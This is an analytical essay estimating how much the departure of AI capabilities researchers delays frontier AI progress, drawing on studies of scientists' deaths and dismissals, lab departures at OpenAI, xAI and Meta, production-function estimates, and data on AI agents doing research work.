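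Most of the extra work came from people who had done little in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions, but drew on more recent research and ideas from outside the subfield, and mostly did not build on the star's work. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers arrived mainly where the star had been especially eminent, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with the star. Few of the stars could have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 sat on the funding panels of the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals in that time.

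This is the best evidence that losing a leader doesn't necessarily slow a field, and might even help it. But the count excludes the star's own papers, so it shows only that newcomers made up for the work lost from the star's collaborators. The newcomers also came from other subfields, which may have been set back when they left.

Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do nearly all the work. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to most biology, because an outsider with a better idea for training a large model cannot test it at full scale without a lab's chips. Fewer newcomers also seemed to arrive where the existing researchers were close-knit, though the evidence for this is weaker. A departure could still make room for other ideas inside a lab, because research leaders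 decide which ideas get computing power. When one leaves, a colleague whose idea was repeatedly passed over may get to try it.

### Departments that lost or gained talent

German universities recovered much less well from the dismissals that began in 1933. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the effects of these dismissals with those of Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. Losing a star scientist did much more damage than losing an ordinary one. Research now depends more on expensive equipment, so the fourfold difference between people and facilities may no longer hold.

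An earlier paper by Waldinger, *Peer effects in science*, examines the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. They did not become less productive when colleagues in their own department lost theirs, even if those colleagues were outstanding. But losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to Waldinger's estimates as cited by Jaravel and colleagues. Scientists' output seems to have depended far more on their coauthors than on other colleagues in their department.

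If the remaining scientists were about as productive as before, the departments must have fallen behind mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and could not hire equally good replacements. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so physics as a whole lost much less than German physics did.

The Soviet mathematicians described earlier are an example of researchers arriving rather than leaving. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in an NBER paper that the Americans who faced the most competition from them published less and were also less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The effects differed between countries, depending on how many émigrés arrived and how closely the country's mathematicians were connected to the world market for publications.

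The German and American cases are hard to reconcile, because German departments could not make up for losing excellent scientists, yet American mathematics gained little in total from the ones it acquired. Part of the explanation may be that American mathematics had a limited number of posts and journal pages. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might have a similar problem, because hiring a brilliant researcher would partly change whose experiments it ran, not how many.

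### The group that founded Anthropic

There are too few frontier labs for a study like these, so the evidence about AI comes from a handful of cases. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The founders included Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped work out how language models improve with size, data and computing power. If losing researchers can slow a lab down, this departure should have slowed OpenAI.

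OpenAI took longer to release its next major model after the researchers left, but probably not only because they left. It had taken about 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and then took nearly three years to release GPT-4, in March 2023. However, it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it launched ChatGPT while it was still testing and adjusting the new model. GPT-4 also needed much more computing power than GPT-3, so it would probably have taken longer in any case. Progress also continued outside OpenAI. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model that beat GPT-3 on nearly all the tests they had in common.

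Anthropic released its first Claude model little more than two years after it was founded, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders' departure from OpenAI had given the industry another company able to train models near the frontier. It may have set OpenAI back some months, but the founders kept doing capabilities work alongside their safety research, and investors gave them billions of dollars to do it. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to existing labs. Even so, the departure probably sped up AI progress overall, although the founders left partly because they were concerned about safety.

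The founders may have lost less than most people do when they change employers, because they left together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who depended most on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. This suggests that when AI researchers leave as a group, they may be harder for the old lab to replace, as Alexander argued about strikes, and may also find it easier to build a competitor.

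### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. The case shows how much bargaining power the staff had, but because they stayed, it doesn't show how well OpenAI could have replaced them.

Many of OpenAI's leaders left in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned and soon started Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment work with Sutskever, went to Anthropic, and John Schulman followed in August. In September, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, all announced their departures on the same day. Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Zoph was among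 the colleagues who joined her.

OpenAI promoted replacements from within, as the German companies had. Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, and Mark Chen took charge of research after McGrew left. The quality of the company's models did not visibly decline. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and in December it announced a much stronger successor, o3. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI was still among the leaders in late 2026.

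Two or three good models soon after a researcher leaves do not show that a lab has easily replaced that person. OpenAI had begun the research behind o1 while Sutskever was still there, so it was partly using ideas that the people who left had helped to develop. When star scientists died, their coauthors also seem to have had shared ideas left to work on, which could explain why the coauthors' output took three or four years to fall clearly. With the same lag, the effect of Sutskever's departure would appear between 2027 and 2028, though it might come sooner in a field as fast as AI.

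### xAI's founders

xAI's record seems to support the opposite conclusion. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 with 11 researchers and engineers, most of whom had left by 2026. In July 2025, before many of those exits, xAI released Grok 4, which set records on several difficult tests. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The founders' exits may have contributed to the decline, since a small company depends heavily on the people who designed its training methods. But some researchers may have left because they could see the company was falling behind. A dispute with the owner could also cause both resignations and poor research. Nobody can tell how much of the decline would have happened if they had stayed.

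If the departures did set xAI back, they did little to slow progress at the frontier, because other labs were already level with xAI or ahead of it. At least one founder, Kyle Kosic, went to OpenAI, so some of the experience xAI lost helped a competitor.

### Meta's hiring as a reverse test

If a few exceptional people largely determine how good a lab's models are, a company that hires enough of them should reach the frontier. Meta tried to do this with its 2025 hiring drive, and released the model Muse Wonder in October 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, scored it at 44 on an index of general ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version, so Meta's best model may have been closer to Anthropic's.

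The gap is evidence against the simplest version of the belief that star researchers are irreplaceable, but it doesn't show that the new staff made no difference. Meta started from behind. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users in April 2025, and without the new researchers its next models might have been worse. The scores, 44 for Meta and 65 for Anthropic, also don't measure the companies' relative research ability or how many months behind Meta was.

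Meta was also losing research scientists about as fast as it hired them. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and Yann LeCun, for years its best-known scientist, left soon afterwards to start his own company. Newcomers seem to have partly replaced existing researchers, a little as Soviet émigrés did in American mathematics.

How Meta built its team may also have mattered. Anthropic's founders had trained large models together, whereas Meta brought together people from several labs who often had not. Jaravel and colleagues found that a partnership between inventors becomes more valuable as they learn to work together, so its value does not depend only on how well they suit each other at the start. Meta may therefore have paid for talented individuals without getting the part of their productivity that depended on their old teams. The results for inventors after bankruptcies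 fit this explanation too. But Anthropic had also had five years to develop its methods, which could explain the difference on its own.

OpenAI lost more than 20 people to Meta and remained at the frontier. A lab can evidently survive the loss of some famous researchers, at least when it is large, rich and still able to attract others.

### Why delays are hard to detect

All these companies were buying more computing power throughout the period, which could easily hide a slowdown caused by the departures. Suppose extra chips alone would have made a lab's models improve 50% faster, and losing its research leaders cut that faster pace by a tenth. The models would still improve 35% faster than before, and an outsider might conclude that the departures had done no harm.

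Most of the researchers who left also kept working on advanced AI. Amodei and Murati founded companies that train their own models, and Kosic moved between frontier labs. Leike left for a safety job, but he had already been doing safety work at OpenAI. These moves show how labs cope when they lose people to competitors, which takes little labour away from the industry, so they are poor tests of what happens when someone stops doing capabilities work. Coxon did stop, but only in September 2026, which is too recent for any effect on Anthropic's models to be clear.

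We don't know what GPT-4 would have been like if Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI. The studies of deaths compare scientists who lost a coauthor with thousands of similar scientists whose coauthors survived, but no lab in 2020 was similar enough to OpenAI for such a comparison. Google, for example, had more money and computing power and was slower to turn its language models into products.

Even a good comparison might miss effects as small as the earlier examples imply. On those figures, if 20 average researchers left the industry and nobody made up for any of their work, after a year the frontier would be about 18 hours behind where it would otherwise have been. If each of the 20 had done as much as 100 average researchers, it would be 73 days behind. Labs sometimes delay a release by longer than that for other reasons. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished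 training it.

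## How much progress depends on researchers and how much on computing power

Economists can use a production function, a formula for how much a lab produces from given amounts of each input, to separate the effect of losing researchers from the effect of buying more chips. This can help estimate the labour effect e, which is how sensitive progress is to capability labour. Earlier examples assumed that e was 0.5.

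### A formula for research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard version, in which a lab's algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ allows the next improvement to become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. F combines computing power and labour into a single quantity, research effort:

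F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the weight of computing power relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is zero, the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. A haulage firm with ten of each has to park a lorry when a driver quits, but a firm with ten lorries and twelve drivers can keep them all running. If σ is well above one, a lab that loses researchers can make up much of the loss by running more experiments, for example by trying hundreds of settings instead of working out which ones are promising.

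Suppose that researchers and computing power matter equally at some balanced level of computing power per researcher. The table shows the percentage by which research effort falls when 1% of researchers leave.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | A quarter of the balanced compute per researcher | Balanced | Four times the balanced compute per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
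| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Losing researchers slows progress most when researchers and computing power are hard to substitute for each other and researchers are scarcer, as in the top right of the table. If substitution is equally hard but a lab's staff already have more good ideas than its chips can test, a departure slows progress only a little. Predicting the effect of a departure therefore requires knowing which input is scarcer as well as the elasticity of substitution, σ.

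The exponent λ allows for diminishing returns to people working in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the stepping-on-toes parameter. When λ is below one, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. For the same reason, losing researchers slows progress less than proportionally. If λ is 0.5, a 10% fall in research effort slows progress by about 5%.

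For a small loss of staff, e is the relevant number from the table times λ. With 0.5 from the middle column and a λ of 0.5, e is 0.25.

### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion, in which they rapidly improve themselves without more chips. That depends partly on σ, so they tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their spending. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

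Their method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research they want to do. When pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, such a lab will use σ% more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is their average pay and r is the price of a unit of computing power. They allowed the constant to differ between companies.

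The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, was 2.58. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one, so on this estimate computing power is a good substitute for researchers. A lab that lost researchers could recover much of the lost progress by buying more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. They calculated this by dividing the lab's research compute by the computing power it uses for training, with an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments as models grow; a test that was informative for GPT-2 might reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative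 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other.

### Why the measure reverses the result

The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a hundredth of what it was, researchers' pay doubles, and a frontier experiment uses 1,000 times as much computing power. Relative to pay, a unit of computing power then costs 1/200 as much as before, but a frontier experiment costs five times as much.

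Wages fell as a share of labs' spending during the period Whitfill and Wu studied. If labs spent the rest on computing power, which was getting cheaper, the shift suggests that computing power was replacing labour. If they spent it on frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, the shift suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu didn't choose between the two estimates. The data are somewhat better for the first. But adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. When they calculated compute prices differently in one robustness check, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, so even raw computing power looked like a mild complement to labour. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

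Both estimates rest on a rough guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio varied, which it probably did. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means the number of frontier experiments never changes. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group, has since estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a released product.

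*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also casts doubt on a very low σ, arguing that computing power and thought are probably easier to substitute for each other in AI research than inputs are in other industries. For instance, better planning can let a small experiment replace a large one. Labs also bid fiercely for both chips and researchers, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of exactly zero, because adding more of the plentiful input would then achieve nothing.

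### Experiments that could settle it

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu co-wrote it. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether research needs larger experiments as training runs grow.

One proposed experiment is for labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare how much progress each team makes. This would avoid a weakness of the spending data, which is that a lab may hire people and buy chips for the same reason, such as a promising new idea. Because the experiment would be expensive, one suggestion is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

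Suppose a manager expects to go 20% faster with twice the researchers, 30% faster with twice the computing power and 60% faster with both. The 20% figure implies a labour effect of about 0.26, since 2^0.26 is 1.2. If σ were one, the separate gains would multiply to 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or 56%. The manager expects slightly more, 60%, so the inputs are mild complements.

To predict the effect of departures, it would be better to ask about losing a tenth of the researchers than about doubling their number. The two questions could give different estimates of how much progress depends on researchers, because a lab that lost people could drop its least promising projects, while one that doubled its staff might struggle to keep everyone usefully busy.

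### What people in the field expect

None of the available surveys asked lab staff how much fewer researchers would slow them down. A few asked about nearby questions.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used informal polls on how computing power affects the speed of research. The median answer among 185 people on Twitter was that ten times as much computing power would make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers thought that a tenth as much would cut their speed to 60% of its current level. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier labs, whose work needs more computing power. That implies that progress slows by about 0.4% for each 1% of computing power lost. They also guessed that 30 times as many workers would make progress three times as fast in a lab already short of computing power for experiments. That implies that each 1% increase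 in workers speeds up progress by about 0.32% on average.

*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* describes interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. Labour would be 900 times as plentiful, but the researchers expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the researchers' estimates of how much faster AI would advance ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a typical value of about five. A fivefold gain from 900 times the labour implies an average labour effect of 0.24, and the full range of answers implies 0.06 to 0.44. Losing a few people today could have a larger effect than this average suggests, because the last copies added would be much less useful than a lab's current staff.

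By contrast, an older paper, *Resource Democratization* (2024), surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about their projects and found that they were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about computing power. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. But few AI researchers work on frontier models, and those with modest projects may have all the chips they need.

Some researchers also contribute much more than the average. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments. This skill becomes more valuable when computing power is scarce,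 because each wasted experiment uses up a larger share of what is available. A shortage of chips may therefore make the loss of an ordinary engineer matter less and the loss of a researcher with excellent judgement matter more.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model that partly replaced *Takeoff Forecast*, treats this judgement (research taste) separately from coding. Only some of its numbers come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

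### A plausible labour effect

Economists had tried to measure the labour effect before the rise of chatbots. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) covers models published between 2012 and 2021 that recognise images or find objects in them. It compares each model's improvement over earlier ones with the computing power behind it and the quality of its authors, judged by their publication records. In the combined results, a 1% increase in research talent was associated with 0.28 to 0.30% faster progress, and a 1% increase in computing power with 0.15 to 0.18%. The estimates of σ were close to one. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

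Labs' budgets provide a more recent clue. If the last million dollars a lab spent on chips produced more progress than the last million it spent on staff, the lab would have done better to hire fewer people and buy more chips. A lab that has found the best balance therefore spends on researchers in proportion to their effect. Cunningham and colleagues show that the percentage by which research effort falls when labour falls by 1% then equals labour's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make the number 0.33. Multiplying by λ lowers it to about 0.17 if λ is 0.5. Labs may get the balance wrong, but their spending would still reflect what they believe researchers contribute.

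These figures describe research effort and algorithms, but AI also advances because labs train models with more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms let labs do about 3.5 times as much with the same computing power each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At those rates, algorithms account for a little under half of progress. If a lab keeps buying chips as planned, a 1% slowdown in algorithmic progress slows its overall progress by less than 0.5%.

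*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that historical estimates probably exaggerate the returns to research effort. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips.

A labour effect of 0.3 therefore seems a reasonable central guess for today's labs, though it may be slightly high. An effect of 1 is close to an upper limit, because it requires that labour be the only constraint on progress and that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

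### From departures to days

Suppose 1% of capabilities researchers leave and hiring makes up for 60% of their work, as in one of the supply and demand examples, so the industry loses 0.4% of its capability labour. With a labour effect of 0.3, progress slows by

0.3 × 0.4% = 0.12%

Over a year, the frontier falls behind by 0.12% of 365 days, or about half a day. With a labour effect of 1, the delay is about a day and a half. All the inputs are illustrative.

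| Researchers who leave | Net loss of labour | Delay after a year, labour effect 0.3 | Delay after a year, labour effect 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.4 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 4% | 4.4 days | 14.6 days |

In an industry of 5,000 researchers, the top row corresponds to 50 departures. Each departure delays frontier progress by about 13 minutes a year if the labour effect is 0.3, and by 42 minutes if it is 1.

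The delays in the bottom row are probably too short, because labs would run short of good candidates if a tenth of their researchers left at once. If the net loss rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per departure, the delays would be 6.6 and 22 days. They would also be longer if the people who left were unusually good at choosing experiments.

In the usual model, the delay after a decade is less than ten times these figures, because improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. An industry that has fallen behind therefore has slightly easier problems left to solve and can catch up a little.

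The size of that correction depends on how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their main calculation that it has been tripling every year. At that rate, it grows by 0.12% in about ten hours. If the industry were permanently short of 0.12% of its research effort, it would reach every future level of effort about ten hours late, and the delay at the frontier would eventually level off at about ten hours. Slower growth in research effort would allow a longer delay, as would a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up research.

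### Extra time for every safety researcher

Even a half-day delay might be valuable, because everyone working on safety gets the extra time. Some people who want to slow AI argue that delaying it can therefore be more useful than doing safety research. If someone delays dangerous AI by m years while P people are working on safety, the field gains P × m researcher-years. Someone who spends T years on safety research adds at most T researcher-years. On this reasoning, the delay does more good whenever P × m is greater than T.

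A capabilities researcher who moves to safety both slows AI progress and adds to safety research. Suppose the 50 researchers in the top row of the table move, and the field has about 1,000 technical safety researchers. With a labour effect of 0.3, the move delays AI progress by 0.44 days over a year, which gives the field 438 researcher-days, or 1.2 researcher-years. With a labour effect of 1, the delay gives it four researcher-years. If each mover displaces half a person from safety work, the 50 movers directly add 25 researcher-years in the same year. That is about 21 times as much as the delay adds with a labour effect of 0.3, and about six times as much with a labour effect of 1.

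If 500 people move instead of 50, their direct work and the delay both grow tenfold, so the comparison stays about the same. In practice, a field of 1,000 people might struggle to find jobs and supervisors for so many newcomers.

Counting more people as safety researchers raises the value of the delay relative to the direct work. If the field has 3,000 people, which is closer to the broader estimate by 80,000 Hours, the direct work is worth about seven times as much as the delay with a labour effect of 0.3, and twice as much with a labour effect of 1.

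Diminishing returns to parallel work also favour the delay. Adding 25 researchers to a field of 1,000 increases its labour by 2.5%, but with a λ of 0.5, progress speeds up by only about 1.25%. Giving the existing researchers more time avoids this problem because it doesn't add people working in parallel. For the smaller labour effect and a field of 1,000, diminishing returns roughly halve the advantage of direct work, from 21 times to ten. They matter most for research that has to happen in sequence, such as a long experiment whose result determines the next one.

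Slowing AI is most plausible as a reason to move for an exceptionally productive researcher, because the delay she causes could matter more than her own safety work. Suppose someone who leads large training runs does as much as ten average capabilities researchers, and hiring replaces only 30% of her work. The industry then loses the work of seven average researchers. Over a year, the resulting delay gives 1,000 safety researchers a total of 0.42 extra researcher-years if the labour effect is 0.3, and 1.4 if it is 1. Her own safety work adds 0.5 researcher-years if she is average at it and displaces half of another researcher's work.

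A delay can help safety research less than its length suggests. If safety researchers are waiting for access to a stronger model, delaying that model may leave them with little to do. If they are short of chips, they can't fill all the extra time with experiments. A delay also helps less if the labs catch up later, as Christiano expected them to, or if it shortens crunch time, the period just before dangerous systems arrive.

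The extra days are worth more if they come late, when more people can use them. If the safety field grew by 21% a year, as EA Crux Project estimated for its narrower count, 1,000 researchers would become about 2,600 in five years. A half-day delay then would give the field about 3.6 researcher-years instead of 1.4. Governments could also use the extra time to write rules or negotiate with each other, which these calculations leave out.

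## AI systems as substitutes for departing researchers

The estimates so far treat computing power as something researchers use for experiments and training runs. Labs now also use it to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and these agents do some of the research. A lab can therefore replace a researcher who leaves either by hiring another person or by using more computing power to run agents.

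AI agents replace a departing researcher only if the lab runs more of them because she left, or moves them to her work from less useful tasks. If the lab would have run the same agents on the same tasks anyway, they make her former colleagues more productive but don't make up for the loss of her work. Her departure could therefore still slow the lab's research, even though AI systems already write most of the code at leading labs.

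AI agents also affect hiring. When pay rises, a lab that can give work to agents cuts more jobs than one that can't, so the elasticity of demand, D, goes up. If the elasticity of supply, S, is 3, raising D from 1 to 3 means that each departure eliminates half a job instead of a quarter. But the industry loses less research than this suggests, because agents do part of the work of the eliminated jobs.

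### How much of the research agents do

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. A hiring spree might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check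 these conclusions.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few contributions entirely on its own. If that assistance doubles what every researcher can do, losing one of 5,000 equally productive people still removes a five-thousandth of the industry's capabilities labour, so the delay is as long as it would be without AI.

Some Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa of METR has explained why a huge increase in code doesn't necessarily bring a similar increase in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing speeds up the other half, she can at most double her output, even if coding comes to take no time at all.

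OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents can do. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human effort in its research organisation, OpenAI reported in September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
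| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started giving them easier work.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. If the researcher in the running example left OpenAI, agents could monitor her training runs, but somebody would still have to decide what to run and launch it.

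Tests outside the labs give more impressive results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and double about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts such results with the labs' own records, in which agents struggle with much shorter jobs. A departing researcher's work is messier than these test tasks, so OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to how much of it agents could take over today.

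Two other results suggest how many people agents might be worth. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which means they thought six people with agents could do as much as ten without. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with a newer Claude model took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with an older one. Neither result shows that losing researchers wouldn't slow a lab down, because the lab would have had the better agents even if those researchers had stayed.

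### Where people still decide

Choosing what to work on is much harder to automate. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

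People also still come up with most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's report, describes what staff said about the origins of the company's two latest models. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

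Someone has to check the work of AI agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. A researcher who directs 16 agents at once, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did by mid-October, may therefore be harder to replace than she was when she wrote the code herself. Her colleagues could take over her agents only if they had enough attention to spare to supervise them.

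### Why the remaining people can matter more

Suppose every research project needs ten tasks, and a lab has ten researchers, one for each. AI learns to do five of the tasks, and the lab has plenty of computing power to run it. The ten people now work two to a task on the other five, and the lab finishes twice as many projects. Losing one person now reduces the lab's output by twice as many projects as before. Once AI can do nine of the tasks, losing one person reduces output by ten times as many projects as it did at first. Once AI can do all ten, losing one person doesn't reduce output at all.

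Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is a more general version of this example. Research consists of many tasks that need one another. People can do all of them, while AI can do only a share α, which grows as AI improves. Let L be the number of researchers and X the amount of AI labour, counted in researchers' work. While people do only the tasks that AI can't, research output is

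R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an existing economic model of AI. At that value, plentiful work on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage on others. σ differs from the elasticity between researchers and computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

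The table applies the formula to a lab with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 10,000 researchers. Only the share of tasks that AI can do changes.

| Tasks AI can do | Research output, in researchers' work | Output lost when one researcher leaves | Fall in output when 1% of researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4,280 | 3.5 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 7,900 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
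| 90% | 10,990 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 11,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

When AI automates 70% of research tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 30%, and each person contributes four times as much research as before automation. Beyond about 91%, AI labour is spread across so many tasks that people return to some of the automated ones, and an extra person then adds only one person's work.

However, the delay from a departure follows the last column. When AI can do 70% of the tasks, a departing researcher takes away about four times as much research, but the lab is moving almost eight times as fast, so the delay is about half as long. Researchers can therefore become more valuable to their employers even as each departure delays frontier progress less.

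The delay can also grow if the price of AI labour falls faster than AI learns new tasks. With the share still at 70% and ten times as much AI labour, losing 1% of researchers would cut output by 0.8% instead of 0.5%, because people would then be the main constraint. Until AI learned to do more of the tasks, a lab with 1,000 researchers could not produce more than about 22,000 researchers' worth of output, however much AI labour it had.

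Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of the future with different assumptions, mainly to see whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or people. It did in 49% of them. The effect of losing researchers would depend on what limited research in the long run. In 80% of the simulations, the amount of work AI could get from each chip was a tighter limit than the tasks it couldn't do, so losing a few researchers would eventually make almost no difference. In the other 20%, people remained the bottleneck, and losing 1% of them would eventually cut research output by nearly 1%.

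### Leaving now or later

Some people conclude from automation that a researcher should leave soon, because her departure has the largest effect while labs still need her. Alexander urged researchers to bargain soon for the same reason. Others conclude that her departure hardly matters, because AI systems will soon be able to do her work.

It is uncertain how soon AI systems could replace departing researchers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), however, many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested.

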